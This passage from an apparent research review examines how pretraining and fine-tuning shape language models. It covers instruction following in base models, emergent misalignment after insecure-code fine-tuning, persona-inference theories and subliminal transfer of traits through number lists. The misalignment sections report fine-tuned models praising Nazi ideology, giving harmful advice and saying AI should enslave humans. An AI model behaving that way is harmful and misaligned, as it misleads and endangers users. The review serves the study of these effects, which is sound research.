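If this were the whole explanation, the training answers would at least have to resemble good answers to ordinary requests. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned on one kind of task at a time, using between 374 and 1,000 examples. They also tried a set of hand-written rules, with no training. These are the percentages of comparisons that each version won against the model fine-tuned on LIMA's full pairs:

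| What the base model received | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's answers without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems with their titles | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not reported |

The model trained on mathematics wrote in the style of its training data when a request resembled a word problem. It answered most other requests normally, though it tended to end with four hash marks and a number. But the model trained on chess replied to almost everything with a chess game. OLMo's developers didn't deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, so hidden instruction training is a less likely explanation for the OLMo results than for the Llama results.

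The rules are the most surprising part. At each position $x$ in the text, they multiply the base model's probability for each possible next token $w$ by a second probability:

$$p_a(w\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the products so they add up to 1. One rule makes the end of the response steadily more likely as the response gets longer. Another penalises any token the response has already used. The last changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts everywhere. For example, it makes "I" and "should" less likely because base models often used them to start a needless refusal. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

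None of these rules depends on the instruction, so whatever makes the response fit the request must come from the base model. This is better evidence that the base model already had the ability than the fine-tuning results are, since fine-tuning on poems could teach something general about requests, and a fixed list of 15 tokens can't. It also helps answer a doubt about the earlier finding that tuning changes relatively few tokens, which is that a small number of changes could still be complicated. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet knowing which of the other moves to change could be very complicated. For basic instruction following, simple changes seem to achieve a lot, but responses produced with the rules lost three quarters of their comparisons with those of a modest 7-billion-parameter model. Of three sample answers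 in the paper, the researchers considered only one really good.

The same reasoning might explain why InstructGPT could follow some French instructions after almost entirely English fine-tuning. If the base model already connects French requests to French answers, training only has to make other responses less likely. But lowering the probability of "should" doesn't prevent a French refusal, so some of what the model learns from English would have to be less tied to particular words than these rules are.

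### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can spread too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaw. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. But it also praised Nazi ideology and gave blatantly harmful advice in reply to harmless questions. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

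Betley, Tan and colleagues compared ten models trained on insecure code with three control groups of six models each. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same broad misalignment either, and the insecure-code models generally still refused such requests, so the effect isn't just a weaker tendency to refuse. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models didn't become misaligned. Because each group included several models, the difference is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run.

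*Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "Erodes Safety Alignment", which would mean that the harmful answers come from behaviour that safety training had hidden. But Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training. The model replied to every question with code, so they put the questions inside a small web application for it to complete. It gave many misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. In this setting, the new behaviour is hard to separate from the training task. For example, one answer was a script that displays the message "join my cult", which is both insecure code and an alarming thing to write.

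Most studies reuse a handful of questions and a language-model judge with fixed cut-offs. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the reported rates of misalignment depend on these choices and can reflect a loss of ability instead. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy, and left out items from the training domain. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, which is evidence that the effect is real. But models with nearly the same overall rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased, so an explanation has to account for why a dataset produces one kind of misalignment and not another.

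### Inferring a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version of the leading explanation. To predict text well, a model must learn during pretraining to continue the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the assistant. The three authors credit the idea to earlier work by Andreas (2022) and the online writer janus (2022), among others.

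For a training example with request $x$ and response $y$, they ask what sort of character would write $y$ in reply to $x$, and predict that training makes the assistant more like that character. In terms of probability, for each possible character $c$,

$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Suppose a malicious programmer would insert a security flaw half the time and a conscientious one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. One example of flawed code then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it and the odds would not change. The explanation therefore accounts for the control in which users requested insecure code. It can also account for the results on instruction following, since a poem written in reply to a title suggests a document in which requests are fulfilled.

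Taken literally, the formula predicts that the odds of malice should be extremely high after 6,000 such examples, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. Training may approximate this kind of updating poorly, or the data may also favour characters who are only sometimes malicious. A programmer who sabotages code but is pleasant about everything else would fit the training data perfectly, so the explanation works only if the model assigned such a person a low probability before fine-tuning. That's plausible, since few people in books or on the web are like this, but nobody has measured that probability directly.

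Models' internal activity provides some supporting evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. The features that fine-tuning strengthened included one the researchers named a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this feature made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

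In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

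These experiments show that features linked to bad characters can cause the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the model infers a character, because a feature for hostile language in general might have the same effect and also be active on villains' speech. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to find a disproportionate number of them.

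### Misalignment is stronger near the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment caused by harmful fine-tuning depends heavily on how close a question is to the training data. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply replace the assistant with a villain, which should turn up whatever the question. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always fell with distance.

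This correlation probably overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts, and they reported the result from the best-performing network layer. In three of their four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted behaviour after fine-tuning from activity before it, but used more than distance. Their predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in alignment scores.

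The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Both changes cut the misalignment rate, by an average of 52.5%. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect, with models giving more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of code.

An earlier group had found that models misaligned by different datasets shared almost the same "misalignment direction" in their internal activity, which would suggest a common cause. In one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

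Li and colleagues also made models misbehave by prompting them to play an evil character, and in that case harm didn't fall with distance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. This is a good argument against a complete switch of character, but not against a weaker version in which the model infers a character from each prompt and harmful training has more influence on prompts that resemble it. Distance also explains only where the misalignment appears, not why training on insecure code should make a model say that AI should enslave humans rather than give a careless answer or write more code.

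### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning can pass a preference from one model to another through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model gets a prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student", which is the same model without the prompt, on the remaining outputs. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it is sometimes much more likely to name cats.

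Cloud and colleagues offered a theory based on shared starting weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the central step. Let the student start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher have weights $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta\theta_T$, a small step $\varepsilon$ away in the direction $\Delta\theta_T$ that gave it its trait. If training changes the student's weights by $\delta\theta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

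$$\|\delta\theta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta\theta^{\top}\Delta\theta_T$$

This is negative when $\delta\theta^{\top}\Delta\theta_T$ is positive and the update is small enough. The student then moves towards the teacher in weight space, and the part of its movement in that direction tends to give it the teacher's trait.

A short calculation shows why the product should be positive. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta\theta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by $\delta\theta = \eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T$, and so

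$$\delta\theta^{\top}\Delta\theta_T = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The input can be anything, including a list of numbers, so a small enough step toward imitating the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher. The argument no longer holds if the two models start with different weights, because the gap between their outputs doesn't come from $\Delta\theta_T$ alone.

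The theory doesn't predict how large the effect will be, and the rest of the student's update could cancel the trait. It also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed. In the procedure above, the teacher is the same model with a different prompt, so $\theta_T$ equals $\theta_0$ and there is no weight change for the student to follow. The argument applies to this procedure only if the prompt acts like a small change of weights.

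*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a preference can pass from a teacher model to a student without shared starting weights, though shared weights make a large difference. The experiments used small base models and teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points, although one student gained 61 points. Some preferences also passed between different architectures.

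This is a problem for *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, a 2026 paper that treats the teacher "as essentially a random network" when it writes the numbers, and concludes that teacher and student must share their starting weights. The paper also cites the finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with ones drawn independently at the same frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

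A different theory, in a lecture by Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, deals with prompts directly. For a system prompt $s$ (text that sets up the model's behaviour before the conversation), a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$, it starts from the approximation

$$\log P(r\mid p,s) \approx \langle \phi(s),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn text into vectors with about 10,000 entries. That is a lot, but tiny next to the number of possible prompts and responses. A prompt about loving cats changes one vector, $\phi(s)$, and this changes the probabilities of number lists and favourite animals together. A student that learns to match the number lists might therefore come to behave as if it had the prompt. The lecture cites evidence that the patterns behind this approximation are similar in different language models,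 which would help explain why traits sometimes pass between them.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that its strength depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets the adapter's size. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights, though Tang and colleagues did produce it that way in Pythia. It also depended heavily on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that prompt, and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt.

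### Predictions and tests of the inferred-character explanation

Subliminal learning is hard to explain as inference about a character, because nobody could guess from ordinary three-digit numbers that their author is fond of cats. Betley and colleagues also got emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on number lists written by a model instructed to be evil, but those lists often contained numbers like 666 and 911, from which a reader could have guessed something about the author. The idea of a character adds little to the theories about weights and probabilities if it means only that the student has learned which numbers a cat-loving version of itself would write.

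The explanation also did not predict emergent misalignment. Betley's group found the effect by accident, and it surprised "even researchers in the field", although the idea that models simulate characters had been around since at least 2022. The explanation has done better since then. The control with requested insecure code suggested that other bad behaviour might also stop spreading if the training prompts asked for it, and Marks and colleagues cite two later papers that use this remedy, called inoculation prompting. They also point to a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. One would expect this if the model had inferred a character from that period, but it is much less obvious how a general loss of alignment could produce it.

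If fine-tuning mostly selects among existing characters, a few good examples should also restore the original one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that small amounts of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even when that data was unrelated to alignment. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a similar rapid recovery largely to differences in response length between the good and bad examples. Researchers would need to match the lengths before counting fast recovery as evidence that fine-tuning mostly selects among existing characters.

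A more direct test is to put the examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. If the model treats insecure code as evidence about who is writing, it should do so in a prompt too. A referee wrote in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper that the effect did not appear with in-context learning, which counts against the explanation. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* cites a 2025 paper whose title says that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment. A model may need many examples before it changes character, so the most useful comparison would give the same model the same examples in a prompt and through training, and check whether the same traits increase.

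The explanation could become so flexible that no result would count against it. When a model makes a mistake no human would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is simulating a human-like character badly. They may be right, but a defender could say this about almost any odd behaviour. Researchers could guard against this by making their predictions before fine-tuning. They could prompt a base model to write as each of several characters, measure how probable each prompt makes the training responses, and predict that fine-tuning will most strengthen the traits of the character whose prompt makes them most probable. If those predictions were no better than ones based on distance from the training data, there would be little reason to think the model was inferring a character.

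## Experiments that control the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning

When a commercial model gets better at a task after fine-tuning, nobody outside the company can tell whether pretraining had already taught the task, because the company keeps its pretraining text secret. Publishing the text only partly solves this, because a search for one question among trillions of words can easily miss a paraphrase, a translation or a garbled copy. Some researchers avoid the problem by doing the pretraining themselves, usually with small models and artificial text. Others fine-tune an open model at several points in its pretraining and compare the results. In both kinds of experiment, the effect of fine-tuning depends on details of pretraining that would be hard to guess from the finished model, such as how many different wordings of a fact the text contained.

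### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with models that could do little more than count and locate letters in a string. They built some with Tracr, a library that translates a program directly into network weights, so they knew exactly what these models computed. They trained the others on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string came with tokens that named a task, such as counting the letter *a*, and the researchers chose how often each task appeared.

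They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In some runs, every training string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could give correct answers without counting *b*. If $f(x)$ is the number of times *a* appears in the string $x$, the model only had to compute $g(f(x))$, with $g(n)=n+1$. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper because it changes the output of an existing ability without changing the ability itself.

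Whether a model relied on this shortcut depended on its pretraining. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining were about *b*, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings that fitted the pattern. To learn to count *b* properly, it needed both a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) and some fine-tuning strings that broke the pattern. When the share was 10% or 30%, it was enough for a minority of the fine-tuning strings to break the pattern. These models were not good at counting *b* before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning taught them more of a skill they had started to learn in pretraining.

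In models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a*, while the score on *b* fell. This is good evidence that the original mechanism had survived. A linear classifier could also still recover the number of *a*'s from the model's internal activity.

The models also regained the old ability quickly when retrained. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on *b*, models that had seen plenty of *b* in pretraining relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had seen very little *b* took about 3,000. A comparison model that could initially count only *b* needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*. The experiment with removed neurons is more convincing, because the gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not large and repairing a damaged mechanism may also be quicker than building a new one.

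Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on models pretrained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One fine-tuning method cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%, the same as for a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the comparison model. Nearly all the reported percentages are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers classified only 16 stories each time, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the models also differed in their loss on stories with twists. The fine-tuned model's loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

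Fine-tuning can therefore leave an old ability almost intact while hiding it completely. But a model that counts *a* and adds one has still learned something new, however small. The researchers also chose training strings that made this shortcut available. If the new task had required a new mechanism, fine-tuning might have built one.

### Memorised facts that fine-tuning can't bring out

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning can bring out facts that a model is known to have memorised. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya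 Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The model had never seen questions about the people in the test half, so its correct answers had to come from their biographies.

With one biography per person, the pretrained model was over 99% accurate at predicting the first token of each fact when reading the biography. After fine-tuning, it answered questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly, but got only 9.7% right for the second half. Most of those correct answers were dates of birth, which always came straight after the name. A model five times larger, more than a thousand passes through the biographies and a wide range of fine-tuning settings did not fix the low accuracy on the second half.

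Changing the pretraining text did. These are the percentages of correct answers about the second half of the people:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41 |
| Five with the same wording, in random orders | 70 |
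| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the pretrained model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on this date and went to this university works at Meta", rather than that Anya Forger works at Meta. A question that gives only her name doesn't supply the other facts. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could already identify the employer 99.9% of the time before the model had read any of the facts. The facts came in no reliable order, so attaching all of them to the name worked better.

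This complicates the idea of an ability being "in" the base model. The weights certainly contained information about Forger's employer, and the model would have produced it if prompted with the first few sentences of her biography, but fine-tuning on direct answers didn't make it accessible. A model fine-tuned to write out the whole biography before answering would presumably have done much better, since it could already recite the text. With a commercial model, the same failure would have looked as if the model had never learned the fact.

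Including questions in pretraining can make up for a lack of variety in the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, a model with only one biography per person answered 86.6% of the questions about the others. It first memorised facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. Adding varied biographies of some "celebrities" also raised accuracy on everyone else, whose biographies hadn't changed. The model seems to have learned a general way of storing facts with names, which would help explain why large models can answer questions about people whom the web rarely mentions.

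### Reinforcement learning on a controlled base

Mathematics problems allow a similar experiment with skills. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated word problems from diagrams of quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of different animals in a zoo. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They could also turn the same diagram into a problem about a zoo or a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which mostly rules out lucky guesses.

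In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples. On problems as difficult as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning made single answers more reliable but didn't raise pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts), which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20, by up to 42%. When the training problems were far too hard, there was no gain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model happens to produce, so it has little effect when almost every sample fails.

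In a second experiment, pretraining included problems of every difficulty in one setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in another. The researchers varied the share of pretraining data that came from the second setting, then used reinforcement learning on problems from both. With 0% or 0.1%, the model did not learn to solve harder problems in the second setting. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. So the base model needed to know the second setting's basic vocabulary and operations, but it didn't need examples of difficult problems there. Some of its correct solutions to the harder problems had a structure unlike those it had seen in the first setting, which makes it less likely that it was filling in memorised templates with new words.

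They also compared reinforcement learning with mid-training using equal compute. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate several answers to each problem. They estimate that one problem with six sampled answers takes as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of ordinary training. Using most of the compute for mid-training gave the most reliable single answers on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. Using 80% for reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems, although a model that also had some mid-training beat one with reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Grouping everything after pretraining together as "post-training" would have hidden this difference.

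Pretraining text can also affect which behaviours reinforcement learning strengthens. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on general mathematical text and different proportions of several question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning strengthened one of the answering styles each model had learned from its mixture and suppressed the others. If a finished model always solves problems in one style, reinforcement learning may therefore have selected that style from the pretraining data rather than created it. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's grade-school problems also improved scores on MATH, a harder benchmark, and to a lesser extent on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

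### Predicting the result from pretraining loss

Chess gives researchers the same control with real human data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in games from Lichess, a chess website. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles, with a written-out tree of possible continuations before each solution. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

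For four of the model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, they ran reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. The share of puzzles that a model solved on a single attempt followed

$$R = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the final pretraining loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $T$ tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the score at a fixed reference amount of computation, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in computation. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in absolute value after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a lot. Models pretrained on more tokens also tended to improve faster, with a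 correlation of 0.84 between $\log_{10} T$ and $g$.

Surprisingly, the loss predicted the score after extensive reinforcement learning better than the score before any, even though the influence of pretraining might be expected to fade with later training. But all the models learned from the same kind of games, so the loss mostly measured how large the model was and how long it had trained. It couldn't be used to tell whether one pretraining text gives a better starting point than another. The experiments with biographies and word problems did vary the pretraining text.

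Pretraining and reinforcement learning improved different things. In the three largest of the four models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and further pretraining often raised it more. To see why, Shen and colleagues examined the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. A move with a probability below 5% isn't necessarily nearly absent, though. On a puzzle with a single move, a model that plays the right one 4% of the time has about a 48% chance of finding it in 16 attempts.

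### Fine-tuning successive checkpoints

A few developers of open models publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Researchers can fine-tune each checkpoint in the same way and see what the extra pretraining contributed. They control how much text the model was pretrained on, though not which text.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. On some tests, such as MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score never improved during pretraining, even with four worked examples in the prompt. But after fine-tuning on MNLI, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones. Pretraining had taught the model something useful for the task that its answers as a base model didn't show. The benefit of further pretraining levelled off at around step 424,000.

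On other tests, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the base model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning didn't help at any checkpoint. Sun and Dredze suggest that pretraining already presents such tasks in a suitable form. The result would be easy to explain if fine-tuning had helped at early checkpoints, when the model was still doing badly. For HellaSwag, it seems that the fine-tuning data couldn't replace the missing pretraining.

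Pretraining also affected whether the gains from fine-tuning held when the prompt format changed. Early checkpoints did well after fine-tuning only if the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Later checkpoints did about equally well when the test used a written instruction instead. So a model's ability to recognise the same task in different words may come largely from pretraining, even if the model needs fine-tuning before it can do the task.

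*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pretraining can make the same model, OLMo-1B, perform worse after fine-tuning. The base model's benchmark scores kept rising until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. It also did about 2% worse on standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, falling to the level of a fine-tuned checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the drops are small.

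The two studies may have reached different results because they used different learning rates for fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze used a very low rate for instruction fine-tuning, $2\times10^{-6}$, while Springer and colleagues chose, for each checkpoint, the rate that gave the best score on the fine-tuning task. Springer and colleagues found in smaller models that a low rate can delay or prevent the decline, but the model then learns the new task less well.

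### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models' ability to predict web text. At first, further pretraining improves a model by more than it increases the damage from fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model improves too. Eventually the added damage outweighs the improvement, and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

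They also show how this can happen in a network simple enough to analyse. Its weights are two $d\times d$ matrices, and pretraining adjusts them until their product matches a target matrix. The target consists of independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$ (its singular values), and the network learns them one at a time, strongest first. Learning pattern $n$ reduces the squared error by $\sigma_n^2$.

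Now add independent noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. Noise in one matrix gets multiplied by the weights in the other, so every pattern the network has learned gives the noise another way to do damage. For pattern $n$, this adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the expected error. Learning the pattern therefore changes the error of the noisy network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

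Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 1 can then lower the error by up to 0.5, but learning a pattern of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. The network learns weaker patterns as pretraining goes on, so learning more of them eventually makes the noisy network worse. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. Penalising large changes to the weights delays the decline but also makes the network worse at the new task.

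The argument explains a decline that would otherwise be very odd. But it explains only why fine-tuning damages what the network learned in pretraining, which has little to do with how a model becomes an assistant. It also can't help decide whether fine-tuning creates abilities, because in this network fine-tuning can only strengthen or weaken patterns whose strength is above zero at the end of pretraining. That restriction follows from the choice of network and tasks, not from evidence about language models.

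The length of pretraining may not be the real cause either. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so OLMo-1B's later checkpoints differ from its earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that lowering the rate leaves the model in a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more, and that this makes it forget more during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero by the end of pretraining for all their small models, yet the models pretrained for longer were more fragile. So the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though the time a model spends at low rates might matter.

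Rofin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with large steps produces a qualitatively different model from fine-tuning with small steps, even when both reach the same fine-tuning loss. This is a problem for any theory that predicts the effect of fine-tuning from the data and the loss alone.

### From small models to large ones

The finding about memorised facts is the best supported of these findings at larger scale. Allen-Zhu and Li got similar results with models of up to 1 billion parameters and 20 million invented people, and they report that another group confirmed their findings on Llama-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. The problem should matter most for obscure facts, because well-known ones appear on the web in many wordings.

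The effect of overtraining is less certain. Springer and colleagues found no decline in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. In OLMo-1B the decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 for each parameter. If the decline depends on that ratio, which nobody has shown, it would begin in a model with 7 billion parameters only after more than 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama-3-8B. The encouraging chess results don't rule out a decline in larger models. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, but they used only 200 billion tokens and tested only whether the model got better at mathematics, not whether it got worse at other things.

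The 1% threshold in the experiment with word problems probably won't hold as a percentage in larger pretraining corpora, because a model may need a certain number of examples, whatever their share of the total. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, which would be 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion. If the number of examples is what matters, large models will have seen enough of almost any common subject for reinforcement learning to build on, and a failure like the one at 0.1% would be rare outside obscure subjects.

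Wrappers could be more or less common in large models. A large model has so many abilities that nearly any new task will be related to one that fine-tuning can wrap. But developers also fine-tune on far more varied data than strings with one extra *b*, and a shortcut that works for one kind of request will fail on others. Strings that broke the pattern pushed the letter-counting models towards learning the real task.

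The biggest gap is that none of the models built from scratch became a general assistant. They answered questions about invented people, solved puzzles or counted letters, and when they were trained with rewards, a program could check the answers. The experiments therefore can't explain why fine-tuning on English instructions changes how a model responds to French ones. To study this with the same method, researchers could pretrain several models on the same text in two languages, except for the number of questions with answers in the second, and then fine-tune each model on instructions in the first. If the models followed instructions in the second language only when pretraining had included enough questions and answers in it, much of what looks like generalisation from fine-tuning would come from the pretraining text.

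## What pretraining text already teaches about instructions

Ordinary pretraining text is full of requests followed by answers, so even a "base model" has had some training in following instructions. Forum users ask for help and get it, textbooks print exercises with solutions at the back, and companies publish lists of frequently asked questions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have also posted many of its answers online. Developers now deliberately add questions and instructions to the last part of pretraining too. When a small intervention turns a recent base model into an assistant, examples the model saw earlier may partly explain the result.

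Most of LIMA's fine-tuning examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Large web corpora usually include pages like these, so the model had probably been trained on similar text before fine-tuning.

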